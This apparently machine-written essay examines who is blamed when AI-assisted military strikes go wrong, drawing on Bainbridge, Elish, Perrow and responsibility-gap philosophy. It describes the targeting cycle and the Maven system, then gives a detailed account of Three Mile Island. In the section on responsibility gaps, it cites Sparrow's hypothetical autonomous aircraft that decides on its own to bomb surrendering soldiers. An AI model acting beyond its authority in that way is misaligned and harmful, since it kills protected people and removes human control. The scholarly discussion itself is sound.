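# Operator blame after aviation and nuclear accidents as a precedent for responsibility in AI-assisted military strikes

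## Operators, automation and AI-assisted targeting

Operator blame is the habit of holding the person who directly runs or supervises a machine responsible for an accident that design, training and management also helped to produce. The usual examples are the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Early accounts attributed the first to control-room staff and the second to the pilots, but later inquiries traced much of the failure in both cases to the system around them. Armed forces now plan strikes with software that recommends targets, and an officer approves the recommendation before anyone fires. If such a strike kills civilians, that officer may be blamed in the same way, or the blame may fall on commanders and the state, on the machine or its maker,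 or on nobody.

### What automation leaves to people

The classic account of the operator's position is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control. Bainbridge pointed out that designers who automate a plant still leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These are chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

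People are bad at both monitoring automation and taking over from it, for reasons that have little to do with effort. Vigilance studies had already found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is harder still. Skills fade without use, and an operator needs time to work out what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually run plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than normal despite having had less practice.

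Targeting also depends on a person approving the machine's output, and Bainbridge's argument about this task concerns logic more than attention. An organisation installs a computer to make decisions because the computer is faster and can weigh more factors than a person. The person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. And if human judgement was not good enough for the job in the first place, it is unclear why the human should overrule the machine. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also cited an experiment in which performance got worse with computer help, because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Careful review uses up some of the time the machine saved, but without it reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to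 accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine fails to flag.

An autonomous weapon, like an autopilot, acts until a person intervenes. Once switched on, it selects and attacks targets by itself, though an operator may be able to override it. An AI decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends options, such as targets, and leaves the decision to a person. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, and describe the difference as one between direct and indirect risk. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it will attack the civilian unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake in a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

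A pilot or control-room operator who fails to stop a machine is blamed for not acting, whereas an officer who approves a bad recommendation has taken an action that a prosecutor or a newspaper can point to. That may make the officer easier to blame. It may also make the blame fairer, since the officer could have refused, but only if the officer had enough time and information to do so.

The same system can fit either design. Blanchard and Bruun note that the American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. They conclude that a system's category can depend as much on how a military configures and commands it as on what the system is.

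### The targeting cycle

A military selects, checks, approves, attacks and reassesses its targets in a sequence called the targeting cycle, so no single decision turns a building into a target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) details the six phases of the American version. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) shows that the same six were still on the curriculum in August 2026. Most of what the table lists under AI support comes from Blanchard and Bruun, who regard the use of AI in the first phase as more an aspiration than a practice.

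| Phase | What people do | Where AI support can enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The commander sets aims and priorities, and may delegate authority to validate targets | War-gaming |
| 2. Target development | Analysts build a file on each possible target; staff check, list and rank the candidates | Connecting data about a person or place, nominating targets, ranking them |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians | Suggesting munitions, mapping nearby infrastructure |
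| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | The commander approves, rejects or amends the list; planners assign units to it | Showing which weapons are available and suitable |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | Units plan the attack, confirm the target and strike | Tracking a target and keeping its location current |
| 6. Combat assessment | Analysts judge the effect and whether to strike again | Helping to assess damage |

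The second phase largely determines what the military believes a place to be. An intelligence analyst contributes to an electronic folder that records what the building is, where it stands and what it does for the enemy. A targeting officer adds to the entry, picks the points a weapon should hit, and moves the entry to a list of candidate targets. Intelligence agencies may then vet the file by giving a view on whether the staff has understood the place correctly. Vetting is optional, and doctrine reserves it for targets that the commander thinks the staff could easily mischaracterise, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. Validation follows, usually before a board that checks each candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Throughout, the staff also keeps a no-strike list of protected places. Doctrine gives schools and hospitals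 as examples, but the list protects a school only if somebody has recorded that the building is a school.

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) draw on reported Israeli practice to argue that these systems increasingly shape the identification, selection and nomination of targets. They reject the idea that a tool must be harmless because it only "supports" a decision. When an officer picks a target from a list generated by such a system, the system has already narrowed the options.

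A staff lawyer, whom the US military calls a staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the commander decides. Under US doctrine, the joint force commander may delegate the work of validating targets but remains ultimately responsible for it. Consulting agencies during vetting does not dilute that responsibility. Their answers do not restrict the commander's authority to attack, and their purpose is "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". Doctrine therefore places responsibility with the commander, but it cannot show whether commanders are the ones punished in practice.

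The weapon crew comes last in the targeting process. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that planned air strikes take about 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the first sortie, and that about 24 of those hours go to developing and nominating targets. The process produces an air tasking order covering one day's missions. Doctrine gives the unit's planners access to the reasoning behind each target and expects them to confirm that the target is accurately located and still worth attacking. A crew can do a good deal to make sure the bomb reaches the right building, but usually much less to find out whether the building is still what the target file describes.

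The staff uses dynamic targeting for targets that turn up too late for the 72-hour process. This is a compressed routine of finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. Under doctrine, the staff should apply the same general rigour, although it may know less about the target before the strike.

A human in the loop is a person who must approve an automated system's output before anyone acts on it. This could be almost anyone in the targeting process, including the analyst who confirms that the shape in a photograph is a missile launcher, the targeting officer who accepts a nomination, the commander who signs the list, or the crew member who releases the weapon. A lawyer fits the description only where a command requires legal clearance before an attack. Officials seldom specify which of these people they mean. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, wrote in a March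 2026 post quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Defense One (2026), a defence news outlet, reports that Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets. Both statements could be true of a strike even if only one tired analyst examined the evidence closely and everyone afterwards relied on that analyst.

### The Maven Smart System

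Much of this work in the US military now runs through one platform, the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public description of the system.

Maven gathers data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents onto a single map. At Central Command it drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box round each possible target, and human analysts remain responsible for reviewing the labels. A user can then select a target and see a ranked set of aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, compared by time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the strike and watch what happens on the same screen. In the Army's version,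 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write, the software passes the target and the fire order to artillery units once a human has approved. Large language models look for patterns across thousands of detections and let users question the system in ordinary English. Anthropic's Claude was the first model in that role, before a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on its use. More than one company therefore makes a system like this.

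The military wants Maven to speed up targeting. In exercises, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, or roughly one every 86 seconds. That rate does not measure how long anyone spent on each target, because many people work in parallel and American commands prepare target files for possible wars well in advance.

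CSIS holds that Maven can speed decisions without any loss of rigour. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, is less confident. According to GZERO Media (2026), she puts the system's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 after, and thinks that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), which also covers the strike on a school at Minab, quotes a Chatham House researcher who fears that approval could become a "mere formality". None of the three sources gives an error rate. The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 measures staffing and performance in an exercise, so it is a poor guide to how often a cell would hit the wrong building in a war.

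The human check may still be weaker than it sounds. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images, so nobody can repeat a search of that size to verify it. A reviewer can look at what the software has boxed but will rarely see what it passed over. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that users cannot question an output if they cannot tell how it was produced. Bainbridge's problem is slightly less severe here than in a control room, because a planned strike, unlike a reactor, can wait. A commander could spend the hours that Maven saves on closer checking or on more targets.

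### Four kinds of responsibility

The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, holds that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. It says that those who "plan, decide upon or execute" an attack must judge whether it is lawful, and a single strike may involve many such people.

The ICRC adds that they stay accountable for that judgement whatever tools they used. Besides legal duty, the word "responsible" has three other senses that are easy to confuse with it.

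Causal responsibility belongs to anyone whose acts or omissions helped cause the harm. Moral responsibility belongs to those who deserve blame for it, given what they knew and could have done. Legal responsibility means a court can convict someone or make them pay. Disciplinary responsibility means an employer or armed force can penalise someone for breaking its rules, even if the breach did no damage.

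Suppose an air force bombs a bakery that its files list as a fuel depot. An analyst introduced the error by copying the entry from an old register, but she did nothing wrong, because the manual required it. A manager at the software supplier had known for months that the program stamped old photographs with the current date, and he kept quiet to protect a contract. He bears most of the moral blame, though he is not liable under any law in this imaginary country. A targeting officer skipped a second signature required by regulations. The second signer would have seen the same misdated photograph and agreed, so the lapse changed nothing, but the air force reprimands the officer for it. The general who approved the strike acted carefully on what her staff showed her, but a statute makes the approving commander liable to the victims' families for any mistaken attack. That rule is stricter than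 the criminal law of war.

Real cases are messier because causes are spread widely (the general and the pilot contributed too) and one person may be responsible in all four senses at once. The public can also blame someone else. If the newspapers name only the pilot, who dropped the bomb where he was ordered to, he becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, an operator who absorbs the blame for a system failure over which he had limited control. If the manager had known nothing of the fault, and nobody else had met the usual conditions for being held responsible, there would be what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

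## Arguments about who is blamed when control is shared with a machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can protect a technology by taking the blame for its failures, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish drew the idea from the accidents at Three Mile Island and on Air France 447, and from the press coverage of both. This argument is the main theoretical reason to expect that a targeting officer would be blamed for a strike that software helped to plan.

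### How blame stays with the nearest person

Elish begins with how control of aircraft has changed. In older aircraft, a mechanical linkage connected the pilot's controls to the plane's moving parts. In a modern Airbus, the pilot gives commands to a computer, which in normal operation overrides any command that would stall the aircraft. Control has therefore spread to the designers who wrote those limits and to the managers and regulators who decide how airlines use the system, but responsibility has not. American regulations have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft, and the courts have consistently upheld them.

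Certification makes it harder to blame the machine. Regulators approve an autopilot as software, and they count it as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. People handle sudden takeovers badly, but no certificate covers the interaction between pilot and machine. When a plane crashes after a takeover that met the specification, the autopilot has officially worked correctly, which leaves only the pilot to blame. The phrase "human error" adds to this bias because people usually use it to mean the operator's error and seldom the designer's.

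Elish allows that this can happen by accident or by intention. Rules, certificates and press habits can lead people to blame the operator even when nobody is looking for a scapegoat. But some people do have a motive, which the sociologist Charles Perrow described in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). He observed that owners and managers prefer to call an accident unique, like a giant earthquake, because then nobody is liable. Failing that, they call it "discrete", meaning that one part or one person failed and the owner can fix the problem. They resist any suggestion that the system itself was bound to fail, because that would mean admitting that they are liable and that another disaster could happen. Operator error suits them because they can retrain the operator and keep the plant. A military that has built its targeting around one platform would have a similar reason to blame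 a careless officer rather than a faulty method.

When a person must approve a machine's action, as in targeting, critics can also blame that person for the specific act of approving it. Elish cites a 2015 Tesla proposal under which a self-driving car would change lanes only after the driver approved by using the turn signal. Signalling takes a moment and gives the car little information about the traffic, but it makes the lane change the driver's decision.

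Elish writes that moral crumple zones "are not a property of every complex and automated system". Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that overdosed patients in the 1980s and whose manufacturer, not its technicians, took the blame. She compares it with her two main cases to identify the circumstances that make blaming the operator more likely. The accident is highly publicised and the media settle on an explanation early, whereas the Therac-25 overdoses became public only after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. The operator could also see that something was wrong, as the reactor staff and the pilots could but the radiation technicians could not. Finally, the machine performed as its designers intended, so no obvious defect draws attention to the maker.

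A mistaken air strike fits these conditions unevenly. Reporters will cover a strike on a school far more than one on a single house, and in the first days the armed force holds most of the information. An officer approving a target usually sees no alarm. If the file looks normal, the officer resembles the radiation technician more than a pilot who hears a stall warning, and by Elish's reasoning ought to be harder to blame. Suppliers and critics can also dispute whether a fatal error was a defect or normal performance, since every image classifier makes some mistakes. The conditions themselves are drawn from only three cases, so they may not hold generally.

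Elish writes about public perception, mainly in the United States, and does not address theories of legal liability. But she thinks perceptions can influence formal decisions through press accounts and official accident reports. People who believe they were at fault may also fail to use their legal rights.

### Why operators fail when they are needed

Perrow and Bainbridge both give reasons to think that the job itself causes operators to fail, and that firms therefore could not fix the problem by hiring better ones.

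Perrow called the Three Mile Island accident a "normal accident", meaning one that the character of the system makes inevitable sooner or later, however rare. Such accidents result from interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or immediately understand. It defines tight coupling as dependence between parts so close that a change in one quickly alters the others. In such systems, as Perrow put it, "minus two plus minus two can equal minus five thousand", because small faults that would be harmless alone can combine.

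Operators in a normal accident cannot understand it while it is happening. They usually assume that something more familiar is going on, and act accordingly. Warnings don't help much, because alarms far outnumber real accidents and people can tell which alarms mattered only in hindsight.

Bainbridge explained why the person reading those alarms is badly prepared. Besides the loss of practice and the limits of attention, she noted that automatic control can compensate for a developing fault and so hide it until the fault can no longer be controlled. Automation also takes away the easy parts of a job, which can make the hard parts harder. Employers train operators to follow instructions, then rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't cover a situation. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest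 investment in training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) similarly argues that unskilled people monitoring a system would not know what they were looking at or what to look for. Armed forces may face this problem with officers who have approved thousands of target files but never built one.

Bainbridge also suggested that one reason for keeping people in such jobs, apart from performance, is that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. A person employed partly to reassure the public can easily become a crumple zone, taking the blame when the system fails.

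Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. He was right that backup devices add complexity. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to a Michigan reactor as a safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But engineers can also simplify a system or make its parts less dependent on each other. For example, air traffic controllers work in separate sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so there is time to correct a mistake.

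This disagreement affects who can be blamed. If a complex system is bound to fail whatever anyone does, neither its operators nor its designers are to blame, only the people who decided to build it. But if a simpler design would have worked, the people who rejected it can be asked to justify that choice.

Planned targeting is loosely coupled in Perrow's sense, since the staff has days to find an error. It suffers more from the weakness he saw in loosely connected organisations. They absorb shocks well, but warnings weaken as they pass from one organisation to another. A city's education office may know that an old barracks is now a school, while the targeting staff may never hear of it. Perrow's account of runaway interactions applies better to dynamic targeting, where the staff may have only minutes to act.

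### Reasons to expect that nobody answers

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines leave some harms without anyone to blame. He held that people are justly responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. Operators of ordinary machines meet these conditions because the manual describes what the machine will do, so they accept responsibility for the result when they switch it on. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, responsibility returns to the manufacturer.

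A machine that keeps learning after its sale has no such manual. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting and his firm loses money. Nobody told the lift to do that, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. The user of a fixed model may also lack the required knowledge because, as Matthias pointed out, nobody can inspect what a neural network has stored, only test how it behaves.

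Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. He asks who should be put on trial. The programmers built the machine to make its own choices, so this choice was not theirs, and the same largely applies to the officer who sent it. In a passage quoted in Danaher (2017), *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Sparrow accepts that an army can insist on holding the officer responsible, but then officers will sometimes answer for "actions over which they had no control". The machine cannot bear responsibility either, because nobody can punish it. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, since the relatives of the dead deserve to know who was responsible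 and why. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow's unlucky officer is in the same position as Elish's operator. Matthias and Sparrow argue that nobody deserves the blame, which is compatible with Elish's argument that somebody gets it anyway. Elish describes operators as absorbing responsibility where such responsibility gaps arise. Predicting from the gap that nobody will take the blame assumes that people blame only those who deserve it, and Elish's two cases are evidence against that assumption.

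Human approval of each strike might close the responsibility gap. Sparrow thought it would in the short to medium term, but he expected the pace of combat to push the human out eventually. Matthias raised an objection to human checking in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. He wrote that an expert could verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but that if there were enough experts to do this, nobody would need the program. The objection applies only partly to targeting cells, because they do have trained officers. It has some force when an army uses software to shrink those cells, because the people it no longer needs might have done the checking.

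Responsibility may also go unassigned simply because too many people took part. Elish discusses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 called this the problem of "many hands" and listed it among four barriers to accountability in the use of computers. The others were software bugs, blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. Many hands differs from Matthias's gap because each person may have had some knowledge and some control. After a mistaken strike, the analyst can blame the officer who validated the target, the officer can blame the commander, and the commander can blame the file the analyst wrote.

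Blaming the computer can let everyone involved avoid blame. This meets little resistance at first because it accuses no one who could object. But it also leads people to ask who bought and tested the program, so an armed force that depends on the software may be reluctant to blame it.

People who share control with a machine may not feel responsible for the outcome. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, proposed that an interface can create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance between users and the effects of their actions. Someone who receives recommendations all day may come to feel that the automation is in charge. Cummings drew on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 70% of participants refused to give electric shocks to a person they could see, against 35% when the person was out of sight. Milgram's participants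 had an authority figure in the room and no software to advise them, so his results are better evidence for the effect of distance than for the effect of recommendations. Cummings also suspected that people treat the computer as another member of the group to whom they can pass responsibility. She therefore suggested involving fewer people in each decision, contrary to the common instinct to require another person's approval.

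A moral buffer affects how the user feels but does not directly affect whom others blame. An officer who felt that the machine had decided could still lose their career over the strike. The buffer might even make this more likely if it leads the officer to approve the strike carelessly, because an investigator would then have more mistakes to find.

### Why commanders might answer for the machine

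Many military writers deny that there is an accountability gap. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter from a US defence studies centre, argues that weapons have never had intentions and that responsibility has always rested with whoever authorised their use. A ship's captain loses her command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep when it happened, because authority carries liability. Filler attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice".

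Filler answers Sparrow by looking for control earlier. A commander who could not have stopped the machine in its last second could still have demanded more tests, narrowed the conditions of use or refused to deploy it. This argument works as long as someone could have foreseen roughly how the system would behave. Filler accepts that limit and says that a force may not ethically or legally use a system it cannot reliably understand in the setting at hand. He and Sparrow therefore come close to the same conclusion about truly unpredictable weapons.

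Filler describes who ought to be held responsible, but he is much less confident about who will be. He warns of a "moral car wash", in which leaders plead that they lacked knowledge and control, and their subordinates are then held accountable. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a critical review of the literature on teams of people and drone swarms, takes a similar view. It argues that without explicit accountability for each role, the operator nearest the system tends to be blamed, though it contains no count of cases. The condition about explicit accountability matters for armed forces because they document responsibilities more carefully than most organisations. If written roles settled the matter, blame for a mistaken strike would move up the chain of command.

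### The four outcomes and the evidence for each

These arguments lead to four places where blame could fall after a strike planned with AI. Each would leave different traces.

| Where blame falls | Why one might expect it | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | The moral crumple zone, and owners' preference for an error they can correct | Early statements or headlines single out the analyst, the approving officer or the crew; penalties stop at their level; an inquiry finds that they had limited control |
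| Nobody | The responsibility gap, or many hands | The investigation closes without naming anyone or imposing a penalty |
| The machine or its maker | Blaming the computer, or an outright defect | Officials attribute the strike to a software error; the military suspends the product; a court orders the supplier to pay |
| Commanders and the state | Responsibility follows authority | A senior officer who approved the strike or the system loses command or goes on trial; the government admits fault |

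After a single strike, newspapers might blame the crew in the first week, the military might punish nobody, and the government might pay the families two years later. Such a payment is weak evidence that the state has accepted responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against looking only at who must compensate for a harm, because this overlooks answerability, the duty to account for what happened. A government can pay without explaining anything, and Sparrow thought the relatives deserved an explanation.

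When a classified investigation names no one responsible for a strike, outsiders cannot tell which of three things it found. If inspectors had full access and found that nobody had both the knowledge and the control to prevent the strike, that would support Matthias's argument that there is a responsibility gap. If they found small failings by a dozen people, that would suggest the problem of many hands. If they found a culpable officer and the military did nothing, someone was responsible but went unpunished.

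Secrecy also weakens the comparison with aviation. Reporters can usually find out who was flying a plane that crashed, but an armed force can keep a targeting officer's name secret for years, which leaves the public with no individual to blame. The officer could still become a crumple zone inside the institution, through a reprimand that nobody outside hears about.

### When the operator did make a mistake

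Elish accepts that the reactor staff made the accident worse and that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. A critic can therefore accept all her points about poor design and still hold that these operators failed at their jobs. Drug companies should not sell two medicines in near-identical bottles, but a pharmacist who hands over the wrong one should still have read the label. An officer who approves a school as a target after a glance at the file may be at fault in the same way.

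Reason, a psychologist of human error, held in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990) that front-line operators are rarely the principal instigators of a disaster, and that many factors have to coincide, each necessary but none sufficient. This makes the operator's act one cause among many, but the act can still be negligent, so counting causes does not settle whether the operator is to blame.

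A better reply examines why the act counts as a mistake. Perrow thought that most operator errors in normal accidents are "retrospective errors", judgements considered wrong only because of their outcome. An operator who breaks a procedure and prevents an accident gets no credit because nobody investigates, but faces an inquiry if the same act fails. Perrow added that inquiries generally examine the operators rather than the system and its procedures. *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2017) turns this into a method for investigators, who should treat human error as a symptom of deeper trouble and find out how people's actions made sense to them in the circumstances.

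One way to test whether an operator deserves blame is to give other trained people the same information, workload and time, without telling them the outcome. It is fair to blame the operator if most of them catch the error. If most make the same choice, the fault lies largely in the job, and the next person in the post will probably repeat the error. The test can excuse people too easily, since a whole unit may have drifted into careless habits. In that case its members share the fault with the superiors who tolerated those habits.

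If applied generously enough, the method also excuses everyone. Perrow extended it to staff at the reactor's manufacturer who had neglected a warning memo before the accident, because in his view their misjudgment of its priority was clear only in hindsight. By the same reasoning, a manager short of money and an engineer short of time also acted sensibly. Investigators can avoid this by applying Matthias's two conditions to each person, asking what that person knew and could have changed. Designers and managers often had months to think where the operator had minutes, and they had the authority to alter the system. If everyone is held to the same standard, many of them will be more to blame than the operator, though a supplier who did not know how customers were using the product may not be.

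Elish's argument holds even if the operator deserves some blame, because the operator can still receive far too much of it while others with as much control or more receive none. To establish whether this happened after a strike, an investigator would have to know what the officer saw, how many other targets came up on the same shift, and how superiors treated officers who said no. Filler expects AI systems to help because they can record what information a decision was based on and which options people rejected. Such a log might show that an officer approved a target in 20 seconds, but the investigator would also have to ask for the orders to learn who had set that pace.

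## Three Mile Island and the verdict of operator error

Shortly after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed. Two hours later its core was disintegrating, largely because the control room operators had restricted the flow of emergency cooling water. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny reached this conclusion in October 1979. An inquiry set up by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licensed the plant, and led by the Washington lawyer Mitchell Rogovin agreed in January 1980. Both inquiries also found that poor training, confusing instruments and neglected warnings had led the crew into the mistake.

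### What the crew could see

Babcock & Wilcox supplied the reactor, and Metropolitan Edison, a subsidiary of General Public Utilities, ran the plant. Water circulated through the core and carried its heat to a separate supply of water in two steam generators. The water in the core had to stay liquid at about 300°C, so the plant kept it under high pressure with a pressuriser, a tank with water in the lower part and steam above. A relief valve at the top let out steam if the pressure climbed too high. If that valve stuck open, operators could stop the leak by closing the block valve, a second valve on the same line. No instrument measured how much water was in the reactor itself, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressuriser.

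Four men dealt with the first hours of the accident. William Zewe supervised the shift, and Edward Frederick and Craig Faust worked at the panels. Fred Scheimann, the foreman, had been overseeing workers trying to clear a blocked pipe in the system that purifies the feedwater. The times below come from the Kemeny Commission's account.

| Time | What the operators could see | What was true |
|---|---|---|
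| First 8 seconds | Alarms for the feedwater pumps, the turbine and the reactor shutdown | The plant was shutting down normally, though the core still gave off heat |
| 13–14 seconds | The relief-valve light was off; the emergency feedwater pumps were running | The relief valve had stuck open; closed valves kept the emergency feedwater from the steam generators |
| 2 minutes | Pressure was falling, the pressuriser level was rising, and the emergency injection pumps started by themselves | The reactor was losing coolant and needed the injection |
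| About 4½ minutes | The level was still rising, so Frederick stopped one injection pump and throttled the other | More water was now leaving than entering |
| 5½ minutes | The level went higher still | Coolant was boiling, and the steam was pushing water up into the pressuriser |
| 8 minutes | Panel lights showed the closed feedwater valves, and Faust opened them | The steam generators had water again, but the leak continued |
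| 11 minutes | An alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building | The water had come from the relief valve |
| 5:14 to 5:41 a.m. | The main coolant pumps were shaking badly, so the crew turned them off in pairs | The pumps had been moving a mixture of water and steam; without them the core soon overheated |
| 6:22 a.m. | Pressure rose after an operator closed the block valve | The leak had stopped, with the core already badly damaged |

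The relief-valve light misled the crew from the start. It was wired to the electrical signal that opened the valve, so it went out when the control system cut the signal, whether the valve had closed or jammed open. The utility had installed the light after an incident the year before in which operators could not tell whether the valve was open, but the light only partly solved that problem.

The crew had other evidence of a leak. Steam and hot water were flowing down a drain pipe with a temperature sensor, and one of the plant's emergency procedures listed a reading of 200°F as a sign that the relief valve was open. Zewe recalled readings of around 230°F. He discounted them because the relief valve or one beside it had been leaking slightly for some time and the pipe usually ran hot. The gauges for the tank that collected the discharge were on the back of the control panel, where nobody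 at the front could read them.

The water-level reading was harder to recognise as misleading. Bubbles pushed the water up, just as they push soda up the neck of a shaken bottle when it is opened, although the bottle holds no more than before. In most leaks the pressuriser level and the pressure fall together, but this leak was at the top of the pressuriser, so the level rose while the pressure fell.

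Instructors had taught the operators never to let the pressuriser fill completely, which they called "going solid", because the pressure is hard to control without a cushion of steam. Frederick told the Kemeny Commission that the fast-rising level convinced him too much water was being injected. He had never practised for any other cause. Nobody had programmed the manufacturer's training simulator to show a rising level and falling pressure at the same time.

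More than a hundred alarms went off during all this, most of them useless. Faust told the commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The printer that logged the alarms fell over two hours behind.

The closed feedwater valves added to the confusion, though the Kemeny Commission found that they did not significantly affect the outcome. Accounts differ on whether the control room showed that the valves were closed. Elish writes that no indicator there was linked to them. The commission, whose account is less favorable to the operators, reported that there were two lights, one of them hidden under a maintenance tag, and that nobody could explain why the crew had missed the other.

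The commission did not excuse the operators on the main point either, judging that a trained crew should have recognized from falling pressure and a steady coolant temperature that the reactor was losing water. The leak ended when Brian Mehler, who had come in to supervise the next shift, suggested closing the block valve. He had the same instruments as the others but had not spent two hours acting on the wrong explanation. Rogovin's group estimated that much of the fuel would have started to melt if the valve had stayed open for another 30 to 60 minutes. Inspections years later showed that a good deal of it had melted.

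### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, another crew had faced almost the same situation. On 24 September 1977 the relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox reactor in Ohio. The pressuriser level rose, the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency injection. They worked out what was wrong after about 20 minutes and closed the block valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so the core had little heat to shed and was not damaged.

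Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox understood how serious this could have been. In November 1977, Joseph Kelly wrote a memo proposing that the company tell its customers' operators when they could safely stop injection. Bert Dunn wrote a blunter memo in February 1978. He said that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered and the fuel damaged. He wanted operators to leave the injection on until they were sure the reactor had enough water.

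Staff in the company's customer-service department worried that Dunn's instruction might itself make a reactor go solid, and in August 1978 they asked another group of engineers to settle the question. No new instruction reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

The NRC had its own warnings. In January 1978 one of its officials described how a misleading pressuriser level might cause operators to stop injection too early, but the agency did not pass this on to the utilities. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, pursued the problems at Davis-Besse for more than a year. He finally got a meeting with two commissioners six days before the accident.

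Davis-Besse comes close to a fair test of the Three Mile Island crew, because the licensed operators there had similar equipment and similar readings. They also cut the injection, which makes it hard to blame the decision on four unusually poor operators and suggests that the training would have led many crews to do the same. But the Davis-Besse crew found the open valve in about 20 minutes, while the Three Mile Island crew took more than two hours. The comparison isn't exact, because the Davis-Besse reactor was at low power and its crew had different distractions. Still, by this comparison, the Three Mile Island operators had a much better excuse for cutting the injection than for missing the leak.

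It also weakens Perrow's defence of the staff who neglected the memos, which was that their misjudgment was clear only in hindsight. Dunn had described the sequence in advance, named the likely result and proposed a remedy. The people who received his memo did not know that an accident was coming, and they had a genuine technical doubt about the remedy. But they had thirteen months to resolve that doubt, while Frederick had only about two and a half minutes after injection started before he decided to cut it.

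### How the verdict reached the public

Early news coverage focused on the operators. On 11 April 1979, two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* put the blame "primarily on human error". When the NRC issued a report some two months later, an Associated Press headline again cited human error. Elish recounts that the AP story began by describing how operators had made a small accident much worse without understanding what the reactor was doing. It mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it especially hard to control and that control rooms were often badly laid out.

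Reporters had relied heavily on press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the NRC. Management and the NRC were both potentially at fault, which helps to explain why the coverage first focused on the control room. The crew's actions were also known within days, whereas investigators needed access to Babcock & Wilcox's files to uncover the Davis-Besse memos. None of this proves that management or the NRC set out to blame the operators, and what they told reporters about the crew's actions was partly true.

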